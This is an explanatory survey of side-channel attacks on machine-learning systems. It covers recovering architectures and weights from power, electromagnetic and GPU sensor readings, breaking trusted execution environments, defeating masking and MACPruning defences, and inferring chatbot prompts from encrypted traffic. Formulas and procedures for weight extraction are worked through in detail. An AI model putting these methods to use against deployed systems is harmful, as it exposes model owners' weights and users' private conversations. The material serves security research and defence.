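Maia and colleagues attacked GPUs from the outside by placing a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable and taking 47,000 readings a second. The magnetic field strengthens as the cable carries more current, so the readings track the GPU's workload. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution, before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply in the short pause between them.

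Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on their profile to label each reading with an operation, and 96.8% of the labels were correct on a Titan V GPU. They recovered the complete sequence of steps without error for 40 of 64 test networks. Other classifiers then estimated each layer's details, such as filter width, and were right 96 to 97% of the time for convolutional layers.

In a network with dozens of layers, a few of these estimates will be wrong, but the layers also have to fit together, since each one's output is the next one's input. The team therefore looked for whole numbers xᵢ as close as possible to the estimates xᵢ* that described a valid network:

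minimise Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)², subject to every output matching the next input

They rebuilt seven well-known image classifiers this way and trained the copies on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-101 copy labelled 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. The copies had the same training data as the originals, so the result shows that the rebuilt architectures were good, but a thief would still need their own data.

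The errors were mostly in short, rare operations. The classifier was right only 37% of the time when it reported average pooling, which shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring values. The attacker needs to know the input size and send many pictures at once, typically 64 to 96, because a single picture does not keep enough of the GPU busy to give a clear signal. Someone also has to put the sensor next to the cable, which is realistic when a company installs its model on a customer's premises, but much less so in a guarded data centre.

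### Transformers on a shared GPU

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate how relevant the tokens in a text are to one another. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified the number of layers and heads in transformers without physical access to the hardware.

NVIDIA's GPUs have power and temperature sensors that an ordinary user can read with a standard command. Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several customers, giving each a separate share of its memory and processing units. The sensors still measure the whole card, so one customer's readings rise and fall with another's work.

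The team recorded these readings seven times a second for two minutes on an A40, a data-centre GPU. It collected 100 traces per model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. For nine transformers the team had built, the classifier always identified the number of heads and was right about the number of layers at least 96% of the time. It named the right family in 89% of cases on average for eight published language models, and in 85% for eight image models. Running another program on the GPU at the same time made little difference.

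These accuracies measure how well the classifier chose among configurations it had trained on. If it had seen only 12, 24, 32 and 48 layers, it could not report 40. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider this reasonable because popular transformers use a small set of standard configurations. An attacker who wants to know which published model a company has adapted would learn a lot from such a classifier, but a laboratory's new, unpublished architecture would not be among the options.

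The largest published models in the test had about 3 billion weights and fit on one GPU. A model with 400 billion weights has to run on several, and the team did not try to combine readings from more than one. It also let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, although it argues that an attacker watching a continuously running service would not need to.

NVIDIA responded that customers with sensitive workloads should turn off these readings, including on GPUs that several customers share. Turning them off is easy, but data-centre staff use the readings to prevent overheating, so providers would have to restrict access to administrators instead. NVIDIA has already limited access to the detailed performance counters that earlier GPU attacks used.

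Knowing a model's architecture also helps with other attacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the architectures of two Google image transformers to build substitutes for them, and on average about 93% of their transfer attacks on the originals succeeded.

### What a trusted execution environment hides

A company that runs its model on rented computers normally has to trust the cloud provider, whose administrators can read the memory of an ordinary machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator and other software. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. NVIDIA has a similar mode for GPUs.

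The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. It also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the running code. A customer can check the attestation against a published fingerprint of the code before sending any data.

The operator still controls the operating system, or the software that manages the virtual machines, so they decide when the protected program runs and which pages of memory it can access. If the operator blocks a page, the program stops with an error as soon as it needs that page, which reveals what part of the code it has reached. The operator can also interrupt the program after every instruction to follow it step by step. Encryption hides the numbers in a matrix multiplication, but it does not change how many multiplications the program performs or how long they take.

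### Stealing decision trees from protected hardware

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) used this control to copy decision trees, which are common in medicine and credit scoring. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of comparisons. A bank's tree might first check whether an applicant's income is above a threshold, then go left or right to the next comparison depending on the result.

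The attacker sends the protected tree an invented applicant and observes whether the program goes left or right at each comparison. To find out what the first comparison tests, they change one entry at a time until the program goes the other way. If this happens when income falls from 100,000 to 0, the comparison tests income. They then try 50,000, followed by 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the result. Halving the range 17 times in this way locates the threshold to within one unit. The same procedure works for each later comparison.

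For a tree with l leaves (possible end points) and d features (entries such as income), the number of queries grows in proportion to

d · l + l · log₂(b / ε)

where b is the range of a feature and ε is the precision the attacker wants. For the query-only attack by Tramèr and colleagues, the corresponding expression is l² · d · log₂(b / ε). With 100 leaves, 10 features and a precision of one part in 1,000, the two expressions come to about 2,000 and 1 million.

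Sander and colleagues tested their algorithm on trees trained on ten public datasets. Each copy took between 55 and 20,632 queries and agreed with its original on every record. The query-only attack reached full agreement on only one dataset, where it needed 28,088 queries compared with 4,090 for their algorithm. On diabetes data, the query-only attack's copy agreed with the original tree only 54% of the time.

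The team also showed it could read the branches on real protected hardware. On a recent Intel server processor, it used a register that stores traces of the last 194 branches taken and keeps them after the SGX program finishes. With mlpack, a popular machine-learning library, the branches taken while leaving the protected area fill 103 of the 194 places. Each comparison uses nine places, so the remaining 91 are enough for ten comparisons plus the one place needed for an eleventh. Deeper trees would need an extended version of the method. On an AMD processor, the team stepped through the protected virtual machine one instruction at a time and read the processor's counters after each step.

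Whether the attack works also depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions. On SGX, Sander and colleagues could attack OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, only in versions built for debugging. On AMD's hardware, they could also attack one of the two release versions they tested. Developers can prevent the leak by writing code that executes the same instructions whatever the result of a comparison, though such code runs more slowly. Hiding confidence scores does not help, because the attacker does not use them.

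Neural networks give this kind of attacker less to observe because they perform mostly the same operations for every input. Some activation functions, however, follow different code paths for different inputs, which can expose weights. The number and size of the operations also reflect the network's architecture, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) is not designed to hide them.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

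In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, all using an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses, which broke the protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap only recorded the encrypted traffic. SGX on these servers always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team could recognise repeated values and use them to recover the key that signs attestations. TEE.fail extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel TDX and current versions of AMD SEV, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

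An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and customers will then send it their data. The TEE.fail paper showed that such forgeries also undermine NVIDIA's protected GPU mode, which relies on the main processor's attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. The products therefore do not fully protect customers from the cloud provider itself, whose staff have physical access to the servers.

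### Private inference in late 2026

Private inference uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep prompts and answers from the company that runs the model. The user's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the checked code can read it. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post from December 2025, reports that Apple, Google and Meta already ran such systems. It notes that these systems can also protect a model's weights, but users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the systems that monitor for abuse.

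*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes security breaches at two smaller providers in November 2026. At Phala, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but an attacker got past a faulty filter, reached a control function that had no password, and ran malicious code inside the TEE. An attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that it is safe. Neither attacker needed a side channel, and ordinary software flaws like these are probably a more immediate danger than side channels.

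OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing a service called Private Inference with a few business customers. The Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says the company had not set a date for a wider launch. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI was buying more protected computing capacity to expand the service. In a job advertisement, OpenAI also mentions private inference for ChatGPT, its API and future consumer devices.

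OpenAI's companion system, Private Safety Processing, is designed to detect misuse when the provider cannot read prompts. Its software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a limited warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that customers can then investigate and appeal using their own records.

Miller notes that Anthropic has published a white paper on running inference in protected virtual machines. By late November, Anthropic had also opened a test version of its own misuse controls, which let business customers keep their data, but these controls are a separate product from private inference. OpenAI had not published the technical design of Private Inference when the test began, so outside researchers could not yet check which side channels it leaves open.

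## Recovering a model's weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

An attacker who knows a model's architecture still needs its weights. These are harder to measure, because changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the bits that the processor handles but usually not which operations it performs or how long they take. The different bits slightly change the current the chip draws and the electromagnetic field around it. Researchers detect these small differences with correlation power analysis, which Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier published in 2004 as a way to find cryptographic keys.

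### Predicting the signal

The processor adds up a neuron's weighted inputs one at a time and keeps a running total, called a partial sum:

z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

The attacker knows the inputs x and wants the weights w. The partial sums let them search for one weight at a time. A filter with nine 8-bit weights has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible settings, but searching for each weight separately requires testing only 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates.

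A leakage model then predicts the signal from each partial sum. In the Hamming-weight model, the signal rises with the number of bits set to 1. The Hamming weight of 9 (1001 in binary) is 2. In the Hamming-distance model, the signal rises with the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one. Going from 6 (0110) to 9 (1001) changes all four bits, so the Hamming distance is 4. The Hamming-weight model usually fits values travelling between parts of a chip, and the Hamming-distance model usually fits values overwritten in a register, a small store inside the processor.

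### Choosing the best candidate

The attack on one weight has four steps:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. For every candidate weight, calculate the partial sum that each input would produce, and use the leakage model to predict the signal.
3. Measure how closely each candidate's predictions follow the recorded signal at the moment when the processor uses the weight.
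4. Keep the candidate that fits best, use it to calculate the next partial sum, and move on to the next weight.

The usual measure for the third step is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, write as

r = Σ(hⱼ − h̄)(lⱼ − l̄) / √( Σ(hⱼ − h̄)² · Σ(lⱼ − l̄)² )

Here hⱼ is the prediction for input j, lⱼ is the measured signal, and h̄ and l̄ are their averages. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

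Suppose the first weight of a neuron is 3 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, which have 2, 2, 2 and 4 set bits. Without noise, the signal is proportional to these bit counts.

| Candidate | Products | Predicted set bits | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
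| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |

The attacker picks 3. Candidates 1 and 2 both fit worse, and these measurements cannot distinguish them from each other, because doubling a whole number only shifts its bits one place to the left. For the same reason, the attacker could not have told a true weight of 2 from 1 or 4, and a candidate of 6 would tie with 3 here.

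The ambiguity usually disappears once the running total is no longer zero. If the total starts at 1, a weight of 3 gives totals of 4, 7, 10 and 16, which have 1, 3, 2 and 1 set bits. A weight of 6 gives 7, 13, 19 and 31, which have 3, 3, 3 and 5 set bits. Attackers therefore sometimes recover the first two weights of a neuron together.

Real traces also contain noise, which lowers the correlation for the correct candidate. Wrong candidates correlate with the signal by chance, typically by about 1/√n over n traces. If noise cuts the correct candidate's correlation to 0.01, an attacker can't reliably identify it from 10,000 traces, because chance correlations are also about 0.01. With 250,000 traces, chance correlations fall to about 0.002, and the correct weight stands out. If the true correlation is halved, the attacker needs about four times as many traces.

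### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in *CSI Neural Network* (2018). Researchers usually call the attack CSI NN, after the version published in 2019. The team attacked multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The networks ran on microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices. A microcontroller performs one operation after another, so few other computations interfere with the measured signal. The team recovered the weights, the number of layers and neurons, and the activation functions, which took visibly different amounts of time to compute.

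*BlackJack* (2023), which repeats the attack to test a defence, reports that the copies made in the original attack lost less than 1% in accuracy. According to *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024), the most complex target had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, or about 279,000 weights. The paper does not count the attack as a full extraction of weights and biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums).

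Graphics processors are harder targets because they run hundreds of threads, or strands of computation, at once. Each thread adds to the signal, and the chip does not always schedule them at the same moment. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards in *BarraCUDA*. Manufacturers build these boards into robots and smart cameras. The researchers removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors beside it.

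The team first used an identical board to find out when each weight affected the signal. It recorded one set of traces with a weight held fixed and another with that weight changing at random, and compared them at every moment:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In this formula, s² is the variance of each set and n is its number of traces. A value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a probable leak at that moment. The team then attacked those moments with correlation analysis.

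The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million weights. The team recovered one filter from each of its first two convolutional layers. Recording on the older board took 10 days. Mohammadi and colleagues put the number of traces at around 15 million. Some weights needed up to 20 million. Each 16-bit weight then took six minutes to compute. At that rate, one computer would need about 60 years for the whole network, although the work divides easily among many machines. Recording on the newer board took only a day, but the attacker had to choose the inputs. One instruction on that board combines four 8-bit weights, and the attacker can isolate one weight by setting the inputs for the other three to zero.

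Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, cut the number of traces sharply. They attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices and do most of the work in large models. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA's leakage model predicted the activity of a single thread and treated the rest as noise. Kraken's adds up the activity from all 16:

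predicted signal = Σ HD(old sumᵢ, new sumᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance. With this model, the attack needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average instead of millions. A filter also reuses each weight at other positions in the image, so one trace contains several moments that depend on that weight. By combining three of these moments, the team identified one weight after about 10,000 traces. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

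The same team pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The signal still leaked information 100 cm away, through glass. With 300,000 traces, the statistical test also detected a change in a single weight. Recovering weights is much harder than detecting a leak. Each result in this model's first layer is the sum of eight products, so to find one weight the attacker must also guess the sum of the other seven. That makes up to 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, combinations per weight. The attacker must also hold the other seven products constant, which the team concedes may not be practical.

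### Combining measurements with algebra

Coqueret and colleagues use the traces differently. Purely algebraic attacks work out from the model's answers where a neuron switches on or off, but this team reads the switch from the electromagnetic signal. It sorts traces into two groups, one for each state of the neuron, and adjusts the input until the neuron is on the boundary. There its weighted sum is zero:

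w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

Enough such inputs give a system of equations that determines the weights up to a common scale factor. The attack splits the network into pieces and solves each piece in turn, so it also works on convolutional and pooling layers.

The attack copied every layer of a perceptron with 1.7 million parameters running on a microcontroller. The copy gave the same label as the original for 93.2% of inputs. For a shortened version of MobileNetv1, an image classifier designed for phones, agreement was 88.4%. Adversarial examples computed on the copies fooled the originals about 96% of the time. The attack assumes a known architecture, and its targets used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those in most commercial models. Reading the state of one neuron would probably be much harder on a GPU, where many neurons switch at once.

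| Attack | Hardware | Weights recovered | Layers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Microcontroller | Most of those in small perceptrons, the largest with about 279,000 | Up to four hidden layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson GPU | One filter per layer | First two of a deep network |
| Kraken | Jetson GPU, Tensor Cores | 288 | First of two |
| Combined attack | Microcontroller | A working copy with 1.7 million parameters | All |

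Attacks that disturb the hardware have been used on larger classifiers. Coqueret and colleagues list a 2021 fault attack that used memory errors to read some of the bits in the weights of VGG-11 and ResNet-34 and inferred the rest by training.

### Why a model is harder to copy than a key

By 2026, published attacks on GPUs had recovered the weights of at most two layers. In November, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* whether better measurements would be enough to recover the rest. The team includes Lejla Batina and Peter Horvath, who led CSI NN and BarraCUDA, so the paper partly reassesses their own work.

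The simulated attacker had perfect equipment. A program ran a trained network on many pictures and gave the attacker the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum. The attacker then recovered the weights in order, using each recovered weight to calculate the next partial sum and each finished layer to calculate the inputs to the next layer.

Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the full key of AES, a widely used cipher. The main target was an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights and an accuracy of 84.45% on CIFAR-10. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all its weights exactly.

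An attacker rarely needs exact weights, however. The team used 5,000 traces and the Hamming-distance model to build a copy about as accurate as the original. Adversarial examples computed on the copy worked as well as those computed on the original. Getting the same result with the Hamming-weight model took 20,000 traces.

| Noise-free target | Layers | Weights | Traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
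|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference in attack results comes mainly from depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The ResNet-18 attack used 200,000 traces and about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is much deeper than either, with 96 layers.

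An attacker can still use an incomplete copy. They can see where extraction fails, because the best candidate no longer correlates with the measurements much better than the others do. They can then keep the earlier layers and train new ones to replace the rest, which takes less data than training from scratch.

### Rounding, repetition and errors

Rounding is one cause of the difficulty. Most models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues tested, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16.

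Suppose the partial sum is 8, the next input is 1 and the true weight is 0.75, so the new sum is 8.75. The next possible weight, about 0.7505, gives 8.7505, which the processor also rounds to 8.75. About 16 neighbouring candidates produce the same bits, so no measurement of this sum can separate them. More traces help because a different picture may give an input or partial sum that does separate them. But partial sums tend to grow as the processor adds more products, and larger sums are rounded more coarsely. For the second weight of a filter, the correct value and the closest wrong candidate produced the same sum on about half the pictures. For weights late in a long sum, this happened on almost all of them.

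The Hamming distance needed fewer traces than the Hamming weight because it produces fewer of these ties. AES doesn't have this problem because it works with exact whole values and spreads a small change in the key over many bits.

The values inside a classifier also vary less with each successive layer. A classifier gives thousands of different cat pictures the same label, so its later layers discard much of what distinguishes them. Correlation analysis depends on variation. If an input to a neuron is zero for every picture, all candidates for the corresponding weight predict the same signal, and the attacker cannot tell which is correct. That weight doesn't affect the output for those pictures, so the copy can match the original on them without it.

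Ordinary photographs gave better results than random noise because they kept the values in deep layers more varied. The team also searched each picture for the positions where a filter received the most varied inputs. The attack on VGG-11 succeeded with these positions, but with one fixed position it failed even at 40,000 traces.

These results cast doubt on some earlier tests. BarraCUDA's target had random weights and received random inputs, as is normal in research on ciphers, where keys really are random. In the simulation, networks with random weights behaved differently from trained ones. Depending on how the team chose the weights, values in the deeper layers grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. With 10,000 traces, the attack on these random networks got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, but it got much further into the trained network.

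Mistakes can also spread, because the attacker uses each recovered weight to calculate later sums. Small mistakes usually faded. When the team changed one weight by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the partial sums a few steps later were still correct, because rounding removed the difference. ReLU also helps by turning every negative number into zero, whether the number was right or wrong. Approximate copies are therefore useful, but the attacker cannot rely on a later inconsistency to reveal that an earlier weight was wrong.

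Reversed signs do more damage. When all the inputs to a filter are positive, reversing the sign of every weight shifts the predicted Hamming weight by a constant, which leaves the correlation unchanged. In the last layer, reversed signs made the copy misclassify a whole category of pictures. The team corrected this by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures from each category and reversing the signs of the weights where it did badly.

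### Adding noise

Even modest noise made the small classifier much harder to copy. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces the attack needed from 5,000 to about 200,000. At 8 bits it needed 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

To estimate realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues reproduced BarraCUDA's experiment and raised the noise until their results matched, at a standard deviation of about 850 bits. The signal ranges over at most 16 bits. The simulated attack used random weights and 12.24 million traces, and was given the correct earlier weights at every step. It recovered 86% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76% of the 288 in the second.

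They then repeated it on a trained EfficientNet-B0 and made the attacker rely on their own earlier guesses. Exact recovery fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second, so extracting even the first layer would take more than ten million traces. In a rough calculation, noise of 850 reduces the correct candidate's correlation to about 0.0024, because the Hamming distance between random 16-bit values typically varies by only 2 bits. Chance correlations over 12 million traces are about 0.0003, so the correct weight stands out from unrelated candidates. But its close neighbours predict almost the same signal and correlate almost as strongly, so telling them apart takes more traces.

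A noise-free simulation gives the attacker cleaner data than any probe could, so if the method fails there, better equipment will not make it work. That conclusion applies only to the method and leakage models in the simulation. A real chip may reveal more than a count of bits, for instance if some bits affect the signal more than others. An attack can also combine several moments, as Kraken does, or avoid guessing weights, as Coqueret and colleagues do. The noise estimate comes from one experiment, and the noise could be much lower with another chip or probe.

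Models that use integers may be easier to copy, but Qaiss and colleagues left that question for future work. Jap and colleagues had simulated an attack on GoogleNet, an image classifier with 6.8 million weights stored as 8-bit integers. With mild noise and 100,000 traces, the copy's accuracy was 61.36%, compared with 62.36% for the original. But the simulation used randomly generated inputs for each weight, so it probably avoided the loss of input variety that defeats attacks on deep layers. The attack's success also depended heavily on the leakage model. When the bits contributed very unequally to the signal but the attacker assumed they contributed equally, the copy's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

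### Masking and shuffling

NVIDIA responded to BarraCUDA by recommending that users prevent physical access to their devices. A company that sells smart cameras cannot prevent its customers from physically accessing them, so it has to make the measured signal less informative about the model's weights.

Masking splits each secret number into random parts, called shares. To hide a weight of 3 in 8-bit arithmetic, a processor might draw the random number 200 and store 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after subtracting 256. It then multiplies each share by the input separately. For an input of 5, the results are 232 and 39 after subtracting multiples of 256. These add up to 271, or 15 after subtracting 256, which is the correct product. The processor draws a new random number each time, so neither share alone is statistically related to the weight.

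An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, though this takes many more traces. Using more shares makes the attack harder, but each multiplication of two masked numbers must combine every share of one with every share of the other, so two shares per number require four products and three require nine. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes masking as provably secure but with an overhead that grows quadratically with the number of shares. ReLU adds to the overhead because it depends on the sign of the whole number, which no single share reveals.

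Jap and colleagues describe a later design, for networks with one-bit weights, that used 34% less of one kind of circuit component and 43% less of another than earlier masked versions. Its designers found no leak from single shares in up to a million traces. BarraCUDA's attackers recorded many times that number, so this test does not rule out an attack that uses more traces.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications, so the attacker does not know which weight the processor is using at a given moment. If a weight may be used at any of 32 moments, its correlation at each one falls to about 1/32 of its original value, and the attacker needs roughly 32², or 1,024, times as many traces. *BlackJack* proposes doing the shuffling in hardware. Random delays have a similar purpose. Jap and colleagues cite a version that hides the timing of activation functions and adds only 2.8% to 11%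 to the running time of a layer with 4,096 neurons.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, point out that owners cannot add most of these defences to chips they have already bought. Shuffling assumes that the chip does its multiplications one at a time, and masking needs special circuits or instructions. They instead train several versions of each layer, with different weights but the same function, and the device picks one version of each layer at random whenever it runs. A penalty during training keeps the versions from becoming alike.

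Kurian and colleagues tested this defence on EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, using three versions of its first two layers, on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running small models. The peak value of t, the leakage statistic, fell by 71% and 49% in those layers, while accuracy dropped by 0.3 percentage points. The file grew by only 4%, but each run took 62 milliseconds instead of 20. In a small digit classifier, eight very different versions brought most of the second layer below the 4.5 threshold, but the first layer still reached 42. They attribute this to the inputs, which the defence does not hide. They measured leakage and did not try to extract the weights, so it is unclear how many more traces an attacker would need.

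### The attack on MACPruning

A defence with lower overhead accepts small errors in the network's computation. MACPruning, which Ruyi Ding and colleagues published in 2025, randomly skips some of the multiplications in the first layer, but never those for the pixels that matter most for accuracy. Skipping shifts the rest of the trace in time, and the attacker no longer knows which products are in each partial sum. Ding and colleagues calculated that the number of traces needed for an attack would grow exponentially.

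Casalino and colleagues broke this defence in January 2026. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version for a microcontroller. For every pixel, the program checks whether the pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Each outcome runs different code, which leaves a pattern of a different length and shape in the power trace. The researchers used these patterns to label every step as important, unimportant but used, or skipped. They then extracted the important steps, joined them into new, aligned traces, and ran ordinary correlation analysis.

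The test network had five protected neurons, and the team targeted seven weights in each, five of them important. Against MACPruning, the standard attack recovered 3 of the 25 important weights with 50,000 traces. After the team cut and realigned the traces, the attack recovered 24 (96%) with fewer than 50,000. Without the defence, it recovered 34 of the 35 targeted weights. The experiment was small, and for each weight the team assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier ones. But the same assumption applied with and without the defence, so the comparison shows that cutting and realigning the traces removed almost all of MACPruning's protection.

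The attack even found the unimportant weights it targeted, because the chip leaked information about each one while processing the important weight after it.

Removing the checks from the program would not be enough, because skipping a multiplication still looks different in a trace from performing one. The device never skips the multiplications for important pixels. If it skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a given one in all of 20 traces is about one in a million. An attacker can therefore identify the important pixels from a few dozen traces, then remove the others as before.

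## Inferring prompts and answers from traffic, timing and shared memory

A company that runs a language model wants to protect its weights, and its users want to keep their prompts and answers private. The techniques that make chatbots fast and cheap can expose those prompts and answers. Providers stream each answer, sending tokens as soon as the model produces them, so the network traffic follows the text piece by piece. They also cache earlier work, which speeds up replies to repeated prompts. Many users share the same hardware, and one program can sometimes measure another's effects on it.

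### Packet sizes

Chatbots encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. TLS hides what a packet contains but not how long it is:

size of the encrypted packet = size of the text + a constant

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and hosts language models, gave an example in a March 2024 blog post. Its engineers asked a model about Portugal and recorded the streamed answer. The first packet was 95 bytes and carried the four-letter token "Port", and the second was 93 bytes and carried the two-letter token "ug". The rest of each packet took up 91 bytes, so anyone can find a token's length by subtracting 91 from the packet's size.

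Far fewer sensible answers fit a sequence of 200 token lengths than fit a short one such as 4, 2. Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to write plausible text that matches a given sequence. The attacker only needs to watch the connection, for example from the same Wi-Fi network or from inside an internet provider. Under ideal conditions, the attack reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%.

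Cloudflare reproduced the team's examples, but accuracy varied widely when its engineers tried other prompts and models. The attacker also can't check a guess against the real answer, and so can't tell whether a reconstructed sentence is almost perfect or has only its conjunctions right.

Those figures are now mostly out of date. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to every packet. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's API used to send exactly two tokens per packet but later began to vary the number, so the original method stopped working.

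### Recognising a topic

Someone looking for people who discuss a forbidden subject can identify the topic without recovering their exact words. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out one topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

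The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering, with recall, the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 97% or more. Scores for Google's Gemini models were 82 to 84%, and the lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

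Conversations about money laundering are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix of one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to support that estimate firmly. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, the projected precision falls from 100% at a recall of 5% to 2.3% at a recall of 10%. One false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce exactly this drop:

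0.10 / (0.10 + 10,000 / 2,300) ≈ 2.3%

If a classifier makes no mistakes on 2,300 conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. That would mean 13 false alarms for every target conversation, and at a recall of 20%, only about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading. But an observer who watches the same person for weeks can wait for several alarms before acting, and the classifiers were still improving as the researchers gave them more data.

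### From topics to whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues set out to recover the text itself. Their attacker watches the victim's connection and also has an account with the same application, so they can record how known conversations look in encrypted form. The recordings reveal how many tokens arrive together and how long they are. In DeepSeek's API, for example, each token comes with about 264 bytes of fixed data. A packet of 804 bytes therefore holds three tokens, with a total length of

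804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters

The team first trained classifiers to choose among ten diseases or ten kinds of legal clause, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Across six kinds of application, the classifiers were right 73 to 98% of the time. With 100 kinds of clause, they were right 92% of the time for a chatbot based on GPT-4o and 80% for the GPT-4o API. Every conversation in these tests belonged to one of the listed topics, but a real observer would first have to recognise which conversations were about medicine or law.

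To reconstruct a conversation, the attacker looks up recorded conversations with similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's own computer uses these as a guide to write an answer whose tokens have the observed lengths. A second model predicts the prompt. The attacker then sends the predicted prompt to the real application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times. Reconstructing 1,200 conversations took about $55 in API fees and a week of computing on two GPUs.

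Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, but they count a reconstruction as a success if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts all followed much the same template. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the closest recorded prompts scored 0.94 on average before any reconstruction, and the attack barely changed that. The legal answers are better evidence. Their character-by-character similarity to the original rose from 0.42 to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, but reached only 0.49 for the GPT-4o API.

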